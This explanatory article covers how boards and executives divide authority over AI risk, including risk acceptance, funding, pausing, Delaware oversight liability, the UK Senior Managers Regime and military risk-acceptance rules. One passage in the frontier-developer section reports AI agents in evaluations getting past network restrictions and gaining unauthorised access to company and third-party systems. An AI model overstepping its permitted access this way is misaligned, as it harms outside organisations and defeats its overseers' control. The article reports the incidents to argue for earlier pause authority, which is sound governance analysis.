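# Board oversight and executive accountability for AI risk: who accepts risk, controls funding and can order a pause

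## What do boards and executives decide about AI risk?

An organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) must decide who may approve a system, who controls the funding, and who may switch the system off. In a company, the board of directors, elected by shareholders to govern it, holds these powers and delegates them to committees, executives and staff. In a public body, a minister, a council or an agency head usually takes the board's place. These offices and most of their procedures predate AI. AI strains them because one approval can set off thousands of automated decisions a day, and because the people who approve a system can only partly test its behaviour.

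### How a board governs and delegates

Company law gives boards wide powers but few instructions for dividing them. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which applies to the many large US companies incorporated in Delaware, a company's business is run "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, boards mostly direct others to run the company, because directors meet only a few times a year and most have other jobs. They appoint a chief executive, along with other officers such as a finance chief, a chief risk officer and a general counsel (the senior lawyer). The Code attaches no fixed powers to these titles. The bylaws (the company's internal rules) or a board resolution set each officer's duties, so a chief risk officer may be able to veto new AI systems at one company but only take part in meetings about them at another.

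Boards normally keep certain decisions for themselves. In the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, these include setting the company's strategy and annual budget, approving major capital spending, and choosing and, if necessary, replacing the chief executive. Directors also specify the types and degree of risk the company will accept to meet its goals. Some countries divide the work between a supervisory board, which usually handles appointments and monitoring, and a management board of executives. Under either structure, directors depend heavily on what managers tell them. The law allows directors to rely on subordinates, but they should review what they receive critically as part of their duty of care to the company, according to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware.

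A board committee is a smaller group of directors who take on one subject, such as audit or risk. The documents that set it up determine whether it can make decisions. The OECD describes committees as monitoring and advising, with the full board responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. The Delaware Code, however, lets a board give a committee nearly all of its powers, apart from changing the bylaws and matters that need a shareholder vote, and the committee may pass those powers on to a subcommittee. Unlike a board committee, an "AI governance committee" of employees has only the authority an executive has given it, and may have none.

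Boards usually delegate authority through a written schedule. A department head may sign contracts up to one sum, the finance chief up to a larger one, and anything above that goes to the directors. Spending limits suit AI badly because a system that costs $200,000 a year may fall well within a department head's limit and still decide on payments worth hundreds of times that amount. A board that wants to hear about such systems has to set other triggers, such as the number of people affected or whether the system acts without a human check. *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* (Brown, 2026) similarly advises company directors to write down the thresholds at which staff must escalate a failure after launch, and to settle which committee is responsible for it.

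### An insurer and its claims agent

A hypothetical insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and wants an AI agent to decide them, most without human involvement. An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. Here it would read the claim file, check the policy, and pay or refuse the claim. A real insurer, Allianz Partners, has used agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes, but humans still make the decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

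Suppose that in tests the agent wrongly refuses 2 claims in every 100, or 2,000 a year. As a safeguard, the insurer has human handlers re-check every refusal above $1,000, and they catch 1,500 of the errors. About 500 customers a year would still not receive money the insurer owes them. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after security measures. It defines *risk appetite* as the kind and amount of risk, broadly stated, that an organisation is willing to accept in its pursuit of value.

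Suppose also that the board's appetite statement allows wrongful refusals of up to 1 claim in 100. The agent wrongly refuses 1 in 200, which is within the limit. Under NIST's *Acceptable Risk* entry, the residual risk is then acceptable, as long as it is also within the insurer's risk tolerance (the narrower limit for a particular activity). But nobody has accepted the risk yet, since risk acceptance requires a recorded decision by an authorised person to proceed despite a stated residual risk. The risk owner, the named person who must manage the risk and answer for it, may not have the authority to make that decision.

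An exception, or waiver, is permission to depart from a rule in a stated case. The insurer requires a human handler to sign every refusal, so the plan to let the agent refuse small claims alone needs an exception whatever the error rate. Pause authority is the power to make the people who run an AI system stop training, releasing, buying or using it. Restart authority is the power to end the pause once the system meets stated conditions. If the agent began refusing every claim after a hailstorm, someone would need the authority to pause it, even on a Saturday night. A different person might hold restart authority, and use it only after handlers had decided the storm claims again and the agent had passed a new test.

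### Deciding, advising and the five powers

A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular decision that others must act on. An advisory role is a right to be heard before a decision is made, but not to make or block it. People who may only recommend a course of action have an advisory role. People who are only informed of the decision do not.

Companies use charts to distinguish these positions. The most common, RACI, stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights* (Greer, Jordan and Sytch, 2026) explains that the accountable person makes the final call, and that each decision should have only one. Two to four responsible people debate the options with that person. Consulted people offer expertise without joining the debate, and informed people help carry out the decision. RAPID, a rival scheme in Harvard Business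 Review, has people who recommend, give input, perform and decide, but it also adds a role that RACI lacks, for people who must agree before a recommendation can move forward. A compliance officer with this "agree" role has the right to block a recommendation, while even a senior officer who is only "consulted" under RACI has no decision right.

RACI charts often fail to make clear who decides. Greer and colleagues asked 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years whether the accountable or the responsible person had the final say, and the partners split evenly. At a medical technology company, the chart assigned one decision to the chief executive, who was to make it in a meeting with four others. Twelve executives came, argued for 90 minutes and left without deciding. Both cases come from Greer and colleagues' own advisory work, so they illustrate the confusion but don't measure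 how common it is.

The same company resolved one such quarrel, in which its chief executive, head of human resources and business heads each believed they owned decisions about headcount, by dividing up these decisions. The finance chief approved the yearly budget, the head of human resources proposed the total and approved most urgent senior posts, and the business heads filled the posts in their allotment. Ownership of AI can be divided in the same way, into five powers.

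| Power | What its holder decides at the insurer | What goes wrong if nobody holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting risk | Whether to proceed with 500 wrongful refusals a year | The system goes live by default, and after the harm no one can explain why the risk seemed worth taking. |
| Funding | How much to spend on the agent and on the handlers who re-check it | Money reaches the product while the safeguards wait for a budget. |
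| Purchasing | Whether to sign with the agent's vendor, and on what terms | Departments buy tools on their own and bind the organisation to contracts that give it no right to inspect or leave. |
| Granting exceptions | Whether the agent may refuse small claims without a handler's signature | Staff break the rule quietly or let it block sensible work, and soon nobody knows which rules still apply. |
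| Pausing | Whether to stop the agent, and who may restart it | Everyone who sees the harm waits for someone else to act, and the system keeps running. |

One person may hold several of these powers, but when different people hold them, one can unknowingly undo another's decision. For example, the chief risk officer might accept the 500 wrongful refusals on the understanding that handlers will keep re-checking the larger ones. If the finance chief cuts the handlers' posts a year later to save money, wrongful refusals could climb back towards 2,000, twice the board's limit, without anyone having decided to accept the increase. Signing a long contract with heavy exit fees can have a similar effect, because it makes a later pause expensive.

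### How everyone takes part and nobody decides

At the insurer, the head of claims operations proposes the agent and writes the business case. IT staff connect it to the claims database and certify that the connection is secure. The lawyers review the vendor's contract and the notice to customers. Risk staff work out the figure of 500, rate the risk "medium" and recommend monthly monitoring. All four departments sit on an AI committee, which "notes" the papers, and the agent goes live on the date in the project plan.

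Six months later, a customer's lawyer asks who decided that 500 wrongful refusals were tolerable, but no one had made that decision by the launch date. Each team accurately describes what it did: operations relied on the risk rating, risk staff made a recommendation that the business was free to reject, IT approved a connection, and the company's lawyers advised on a contract.

Insurance regulators have anticipated part of this problem. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance tells insurers in its bulletin *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) that senior managers who answer to the board or a board committee should be responsible for a written AI programme. It suggests committees with members from claims, underwriting, compliance, legal and other units. It also asks insurers to consider their "decisional hierarchies" and to address how they approve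 the AI that they build or buy. The invented insurer has such a committee but no decisional hierarchy. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, has a model bulletin that calls for the same kind of programme, and 24 states had adopted it, according to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*.

In the European Union, the insurance and pensions authority EIOPA advises national supervisors on the same subject in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025). The opinion covers insurance AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. The Act classes systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, so the opinion would ordinarily cover an agent that settles motor claims, for example. EIOPA holds insurers ultimately responsible for the AI they use, including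 AI from outside suppliers. It expects them to define clearly the roles of different staff and how those roles interact, but largely leaves each insurer to choose who is accountable within the firm.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a stricter approach. They want every consequential decision to have an identifiable owner, who must be a person rather than a committee or a job title, and a record that exists before anyone acts on it. This could lead to scapegoating, because one person is rarely solely responsible for such failures. They reply that the record also preserves the evidence and the challenges, and that naming a person stops decisions from disappearing into committees. That seems right for the insurer, provided that the named person could have refused.

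Some systems never reach a committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey, conducted for a vendor of control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved AI agents running. They treat the figure as rough.

### Why a frontier developer's position differs

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their directors and executives need the same five powers, but over a different kind of risk. The people whom the insurer's agent wrongly refuses are the insurer's customers, who have a contract and can complain, and a regulator supervises the firm. A frontier model can harm people who have no dealings with its developer. "Risk appetite" means how much risk an organisation will take in pursuit of its own ends, so the term fits poorly when a developer accepts some chance of a large cyberattack and the risk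 falls mostly on strangers.

A frontier model can also do damage earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it, whereas the insurer's agent cannot refuse anyone until the insurer switches it on. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe such a case, citing a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

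A power to approve releases would have come too late in all of these cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Frontier developers address some of the earlier decisions in a safety framework, which is a published policy covering severe risks, safeguards and who decides. At these companies, the power to pause has to cover training runs and internal tests, and whoever holds it has to act before any step whose result no one could reverse. A developer that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, and the world would be no safer if its rivals carried on.

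## When are directors and executives personally liable?

Directors and executives rarely pay for a corporate failure with their own money. In Delaware, a director who oversees a company badly owes damages only if the director acted in bad faith, and a court looks into that only after the harm. Britain's financial regulators make each firm name in advance the executives responsible for particular parts of its business, and can fine them for carelessness alone. Both sets of rules apply to companies that use AI, though neither was written with AI in mind.

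### Delaware's duty of oversight

Directors and officers of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which means informing themselves and deciding attentively, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting honestly for the company's benefit. Delaware judges treat oversight as part of loyalty. Lawyers call a claim for failed oversight a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company, and the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the current tests in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Beresford Booth, sets out these tests. Directors may be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, which includes ignoring a clear warning (a "red flag").

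Under either test, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Zurn (2026) holds in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that gross negligence, which in Delaware company law is close to recklessness, still falls short of bad faith. Directors who try to run a reasonable reporting system but run it poorly have met their basic duty. Directors who deliberately have the company break the law to make money are at the other extreme. Claims against them are modeled on a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive allegedly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs.

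Plaintiffs plead bad faith because directors usually don't have to pay damages for carelessness. Delaware lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter (its founding document), which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or acts not in good faith, so it doesn't protect directors against a successful Caremark claim. Since 2022 companies have been able to protect senior officers in the same way, but not against claims by the company itself or by shareholders suing on its behalf. An officer can therefore owe the company damages for gross negligence even when the clause would protect a director.

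Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers, employees or board committees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The director must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence. For example, directors of the insurer with the claims agent could rely on a testing firm's error rate, but not if they knew that the firm had tested only motor claims and the agent would also decide health claims. The section refers to persons, so it would probably not protect a director who only asked a chatbot whether the agent was safe.

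Procedural requirements stop most oversight claims early. An oversight claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must bring it through a derivative suit, in which any damages go to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show with specific facts that asking would be futile, for example because at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. If a claim survives this stage, the judge has decided only that the alleged facts, if true, could amount to bad faith. Trials are very rare. Meta shareholders took an $8 billion claim to trial in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day. It was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to reach trial, according to an article by Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

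### What separated the cases

The clearest failure of the first test came from Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people, and it recalled everything it sold. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for such a company and let a shareholder's claim proceed. The board had no committee for food safety and no process for managers to report on it, and its minutes recorded no discussion of it even as managers received positive listeria tests. Managers had their own food safety procedures, but these did not help the directors because nothing required anyone to bring the results to the board.

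Boeing's shareholders made a similar case after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular schedule for discussing it, and that the directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, let the claim against the directors proceed under both tests. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) ranks this among the largest settlements of a derivative suit. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, to report to it regularly, and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

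In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers, in a case where McDonald's shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein explain in *2024 Caremark Developments* that officers must report red flags up the chain, mainly in their own area but possibly also elsewhere if a red flag is especially egregious. This matters for AI because a technology or risk chief will usually see a failed test long before a director does. Like directors, officers breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, as the court held later that year when it dismissed Segway's claim against its former president. The McDonald's claim also failed, because the judge found that the directors had responded to the harassment reports and so could decide impartially whether the company should sue the officer.

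In the next important case, in September 2025, the court largely refused to dismiss claims that former directors and officers of Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker, had failed to set up and maintain systems to oversee compliance with the US drug regulator's rules. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* notes that an administrator appointed in the bankruptcy had taken over the company's claims and sued directly, and so did not have to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. Former directors of an AI company that goes bankrupt after an accident could be sued in the same way.

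Boeing returned to court after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back, and nobody had recorded the removal. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Zurn, by now a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court sitting temporarily in the lower court, dismissed the case on 13 August 2026, the date on the ruling. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, who represented Boeing, gives the same date. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and Weiden, incorrectly gives 14 August.

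The reforms that followed the crashes did much to protect the directors from liability. They had discussed safety at every board meeting, and the new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders obtained the board's papers and devoted 95 pages of their complaint to the warnings in them, about inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, and debris left inside aircraft. Zurn thought this risked turning good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. On her account, a red flag must be a sign to directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for a serious disaster. The directors must actually have seen it, and it must point to misconduct similar to whatever later caused the harm. She found only "yellow flags", many of which concerned ordinary business risks or had no connection with the missing bolts.

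One of these yellow flags was that Boeing employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps they had not completed correctly. Managers told the board about this in 2022 and 2023 and described their plans for training and better tracking. In 2023 they admitted that the rate had not changed since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet led to meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a problem managers were working on, not one that required the board to act. After the accident, the US aviation regulator alleged 97 instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier. A board can therefore satisfy Delaware law even if the problem it is monitoring does not improve.

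A board cannot knowingly let a violation continue because stopping would cost money. Yim and colleagues contrast the Boeing ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, in which the claim was allowed to proceed. The bank's board allegedly took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while the bank worked out how to replace the lost revenue. The Boeing directors also knew of persistent problems, but Zurn found no sign that they had chosen to break the law, and the company had sometimes delayed production increases because of defects. The outcomes depended mainly on what the directors were told and what they then did. The scale of the harm may have mattered too, since Yim and colleagues note that the door plug accident caused only minor injuries. They read the ruling as a return to a stricter view of these claims, while Nelles and colleagues, who are Boeing's lawyers, see it as a restatement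 of existing limits.

### Applying the tests to AI

Deciding claims is central to an insurer's business, so a court could well treat an AI agent that decides most of them as "mission critical", as food safety was at Blue Bell. The table applies the cases to this hypothetical insurer, assuming that the law requires it to investigate a claim reasonably before refusing it.

| What happened at the insurer | How a Delaware claim would probably fare |
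|---|---|
| No committee oversees the agent, and the directors never receive a report on it. | It could survive under the first test, as in *Marchand*, if the agent then causes serious legal trouble. |
| The general counsel tells the directors that the agent refuses claims without the required investigation. They keep it running for a year to protect the savings. | It would be strong, as in the Regions Bank case. |
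| The directors receive monthly figures on wrongful refusals and on managers' efforts to reduce them. The figures do not improve. | It would be weak after the 2026 Boeing ruling, unless the reports showed clear lawbreaking that nobody was addressing. |
| The chief risk officer learns of unlawful refusals and hides them from the board. | The officer could be liable under the McDonald's ruling, but an impartial board would normally decide whether to sue. |
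| The directors know that nobody has tested the agent on storm claims. No law requires such a test, and they launch anyway to beat a competitor. | It would probably fail, however reckless the launch. |

In the last case, the directors saw the danger and went ahead. Delaware judges distinguish the risk of breaking the law from business risk, which they leave to the board even when the decision looks foolish afterwards. In 2023 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against directors of ProAssurance, an insurer of healthcare professionals that had covered a much larger client than usual and set aside too little money for the losses. Weinstein and colleagues quote the judge as saying that directors have broad discretion "so long as the challenged conduct is lawful". Zurn cites an earlier judge who could imagine liability for ignoring a business risk in some extreme case, but knew of no Delaware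 decision that had imposed it.

This rule protects lawful experiments of all kinds, including useful ones, but it leaves a wide gap for AI because few binding rules specify how much testing a system needs. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, an article by the law firm Akin, describes AI regulation as fractured and behind the technology. In other areas, such as audit committees, company law gives boards a baseline, and directors who meet it can expect that no court will find an "utter failure". Directors have no such baseline for AI. A law requiring safety tests would change their position even if it never mentioned them, because a board that knowingly skipped a required test would be breaking the law rather than taking a business risk. California took a step in this direction in 2025, when it required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

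Officers have less protection. If a chief technology officer launches an untested system recklessly but lawfully, the company could still sue for gross negligence, since an exculpation clause does not block the company's own claims. It might choose not to, especially if the chief executive wanted the launch. The state of incorporation also matters. Apple is a California company, and Bottini & Bottini's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) against its directors quotes California's rules at length. In California, an exculpation clause cannot protect a director who recklessly disregards a known risk of serious injury to the company, or whose inattention amounts to abdication. A plaintiff would still have to prove the underlying breach of duty, but a claim based on recklessness would not automatically fail.

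Even a successful claim compensates the company, not the people its AI harmed. Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, so harm to outsiders counts mainly when it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost business. Unusually, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety. At most other companies, an AI system could do great harm to outsiders without giving shareholders any reason to sue.

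### The first lawsuits over AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). One came close when it dismissed a suit against a telecommunications company that had allegedly failed to stop its parent from centralising customer data to train AI (Law360, *Delaware Vice Chancellor*, 2024). The shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile, so the decision offers little guidance on how a board must oversee AI.

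Most of the newer suits concern training data. In April 2026 a shareholder sued Adobe's directors and officers in California, alleging that they had knowingly let the company train small language models on pirated books. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026) counts five such suits by 14 August, against executives of Nvidia, Microsoft, Adobe and Apple. Phil Rosen, the shareholder who sued Apple's leaders, filed another suit on 11 November against 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) summarises his allegations, which no court has tested. They include training on pirated datasets and extracting voiceprints, the distinctive patterns of people's voices, without the written consent that Illinois law requires.

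These plaintiffs mainly allege that directors chose to break the law, following an "ask forgiveness not approval" model, rather than that boards lacked a reporting system. That makes their suits closer to the Massey case than to *Marchand*. If they can prove it, directors can't defend the decision as a business risk. But they must show both that the training was illegal and that the directors knew, and courts are still working out how copyright applies to training. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* quotes law professor Ann Lipton, who describes the early suits as possible "feelers" to see how courts respond. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not build a library of pirated copies, which helps explain why the plaintiffs stress piracy.

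The complaints also have weaknesses. Rosen's lawyers cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement as a warning to Apple's directors, but they wrongly attribute it to a lawsuit by music publishers rather than authors. They also blame Tim Cook's departure as Apple's chief executive on the alleged misconduct, with little evidence beyond its timing. In the Adobe case, The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) says the directors will probably rely on the usual "formidable" defences, including the shareholder's failure to ask the board to act before suing.

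Investors are also suing over what companies told them about AI. In August 2026 a federal judge let investors proceed with part of a case alleging that the healthcare company CVS misrepresented the effects of its AI use, according to *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* (Varona, 2026). In early December, *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks* (Corso, 2026) reported a new suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery over Oracle's spending on data centres. A company can lose a disclosure case even if its board oversaw the technology well. Delaware law has not settled how closely directors must monitor the way a deployed AI system treats people.

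### Naming the responsible person in advance

At the hypothetical insurer, nobody had decided to accept the wrongful refusals. In finance, the UK's Senior Managers Regime aims to prevent such gaps in responsibility. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for failures that involved many committees. It began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Before taking a senior management role, a person needs approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, or both.

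With each application, the firm submits a statement of responsibilities setting out what the person will be responsible for managing, and it must update the statement when the job changes significantly. Larger firms also keep a map of how the responsibilities fit together, so that they can spot gaps and overlaps before something goes wrong. By contrast, EU rules on digital resilience in finance place duties, including control of the technology budget, on the management body as a whole.

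If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. It must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach. Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules. What counts as reasonable depends on the role and on what the manager knew or should have known. The main difference from Delaware is that the regulator does not have to show bad faith. It also does not need a shareholder to sue or a board to agree.

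The case most relevant to AI concerns TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018. A technology company in Sabadell, TSB's parent group, had built the platform and would run it. The data moved successfully, but the platform failed immediately. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal. In 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, after a 30 per cent discount for settling.

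The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure that TSB kept reassessing its supplier's ability to do the work, or that it obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform. The supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but TSB did not look hard enough at the basis for that claim. An executive who buys an AI system is in much the same position. Even if a vendor's test results are the best evidence available, the buyer still has to ask what the vendor tested, under what conditions, and whether the vendor's own suppliers are ready. In Delaware, a claim against Abarca on these facts would probably have failed, since nobody accused him of bad faith. Insurance probably would not have covered his fine, because UK rules forbid firms from insuring their staff against such fines.

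UK regulators have so far fitted AI into this regime without creating a new role for it. In its *AI Update* of April 2024, the FCA explained that the senior manager responsible for a business area is also responsible for any use of AI within it. At banks, insurers and other large firms, the chief operations officer is normally responsible for technology, and the chief risk officer for risk controls. Since May 2024 the PRA has also expected each bank that uses its own models to calculate how much capital it needs to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing the risk from its models, including AI models. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before relying on AI. Executives can inspect a supplier's contingency plans, but they cannot yet get a full explanation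 of why a large language model gave a particular answer.

The existing guidance also allows responsibilities to overlap at the insurer. The head of claims manages the business area, the operations chief manages the technology, and the risk chief manages the controls, so each could be partly responsible for the same agent. Their statements of responsibilities would have to specify who decides whether to launch it. If all three referred only vaguely to "AI governance", it would still be unclear who makes that decision.

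### Paperwork, scapegoats and caution

Critics of personal liability argue that executives who fear a fine may protect themselves first, commissioning reports and collecting signatures without making the system safer. The 2026 Boeing ruling gives directors a similar incentive, because detailed records of their attention helped to defeat the claim even though improper certification had continued. But keeping too few records is also dangerous. Blue Bell's empty minutes helped the claim against its directors to proceed, and without records nobody could have shown what the Boeing board knew. A useful record shows a choice, such as a delayed launch or a refused request, and not merely that the directors received a presentation.

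The TSB case lends some support to the worry about scapegoats. Abarca was the only individual the regulators fined, although an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May also criticised the board for not challenging the migration plan enough. But the regulators also held the bank responsible, fining it almost 600 times as much as Abarca. The danger of scapegoating is greater inside firms, where a chief executive could assign "AI risk" to a junior colleague who cannot delay a launch or pay for more testing. The need for regulatory approval makes this harder in British finance, but most companies that use AI have no such check.

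Excess caution is harder to observe, because nobody investigates systems that a firm decided not to use. Suppose the insurer's human handlers wrongly refuse 3 claims in 100 and the agent would wrongly refuse 2. An executive who keeps the handlers harms more customers but runs little personal risk, while one who approves the agent may have to defend every mistake it makes. Even failed lawsuits cost companies money. In the 2024 case about Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, the judge warned that suing directors after every investigation or large settlement does more harm than good and drains money from the companies that the shareholders claim to represent. The UK government seems to share some of the concern about cost, and in July 2025 it announced plans to halve the administrative burden of the Senior Managers Regime.

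Supporters reply that the standard requires only reasonable steps. The executive who compares the agent fairly with the handlers before approving it, and who arranges to watch it and stop it, should have a good defence even if it later goes wrong. There is some evidence that naming people changes how they act. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said that it had improved individual behaviour. But firms have reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey did not measure whether customers suffered less harm. The strongest argument for the British approach is the more modest one that it gives one person a reason, before a system goes live, to ask for the authority and money to manage it properly, whereas Delaware's courts can only examine the directors' conduct afterwards.

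## Who accepts the risk of putting an AI system into use?

Before an AI system goes live, someone has to decide that the risk left after safeguards is worth taking. Organisations with a formal procedure usually follow the same steps. The team that wants the system describes the use, estimates the harm, adds safeguards and states the risk that remains. It sends the case to someone senior enough to accept that risk, who records a decision and sets a review date. Weapons engineers and government computer security staff worked this way well before the current wave of AI, and their rules state who signs more precisely than most AI rules do.

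### From a proposal to a signature

Suppose a British insurer wants an AI agent to decide 400,000 claims a year. The team proposing it first describes which claims the agent will decide, what data it will read, and whether it can refuse a claim on its own. Any approval covers only the use described. If the description includes only household claims, nobody has accepted the risk of using the agent for travel claims, even if the software could handle them without changes.

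The team then estimates the harm. Without safeguards, the agent would wrongly refuse 2 per cent of claims, or 8,000 a year. Each wrongful refusal costs the customer £2,000 on average, including the unpaid money and the cost of borrowing or putting off repairs, so the total is £16 million a year. As a safeguard, human handlers re-check the refusals and reverse three-quarters of the errors. That leaves 0.5 per cent of claims wrongly refused, and the residual risk is:

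400,000 claims × 0.5% × £2,000 = £4 million a year

Under the insurer's rules, a single executive may accept expected harm of up to £1 million a year, and the executive committee up to £5 million. Anything larger goes to the board. The agent therefore goes to the executive committee, which can approve it, refuse it, ask for more safeguards or approve a trial. If the agent decided only 20,000 claims in a trial, the expected harm would be about £200,000, and the committee could expand its use once the handlers had seen how it performed.

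The £4 million figure depends on uncertain estimates. If the handlers reverse two-thirds of the errors instead of three-quarters, the residual harm is £5.3 million and the decision belongs to the board. If the team tested the agent and the handlers on only 1,000 claims and found five wrongful refusals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.16 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), so the harm could be between £1.3 million and £9.3 million. The team would need to test about 12,000 claims and find the same error rate to be reasonably sure that the harm would stay under £5 million. Since the people who write the estimate often want the project to go ahead, it makes sense to choose the approver based on the upper end of the range, or to have someone outside the team check the figures.

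The committee also needs to know what happens if it rejects the system, because a procedure that examines only new systems makes existing processes look free of risk. If human handlers working alone wrongly refuse 0.8 per cent of claims, the existing process costs customers £6.4 million a year, and probably nobody has ever formally accepted that loss.

Finally, the committee records its decision, the conditions and a review date. One condition might be that the insurer keeps its present number of handlers. A department that can't meet a condition needs a waiver, which is a separate decision. The committee should reconsider the case before the review date if, for example, the vendor changes the model or the error rate rises above 0.625 per cent, the point at which the harm passes £5 million.

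### Schemes that tie seniority to risk

The US military has one of the clearest rules about who may accept risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, its safety standard for weapons and other equipment, engineers classify each hazard's risk as high, serious, medium or low, based on how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. The current edition dates from 27 September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement. A separate Pentagon instruction, DoDI 5000.02, specifies who may accept each level of risk. Slides from NDIA (2014), a US defence industry association, quote the interim version of 2013. Under that version, the component acquisition executive, who heads procurement for a whole military service, may accept high risks. Serious risks may be accepted at the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and medium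 and low risks by the manager of the individual programme.

These officials must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the equipment's users must also formally agree, according to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, so users can block the decision rather than only advise on it. An acceptance holds only for a given system configuration and operating environment, so a programme may need several acceptances for the same hazard, according to other slides from NDIA. If accident reports later show that a risk is higher or lower than the engineers thought, someone must accept the revised risk.

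The military rule about configuration would be demanding for AI. A vendor may replace the language model inside a claims agent several times a year, and customers may notice only that the answers have changed. Under the rule, the insurer's acceptance would not cover the new model until someone had assessed it.

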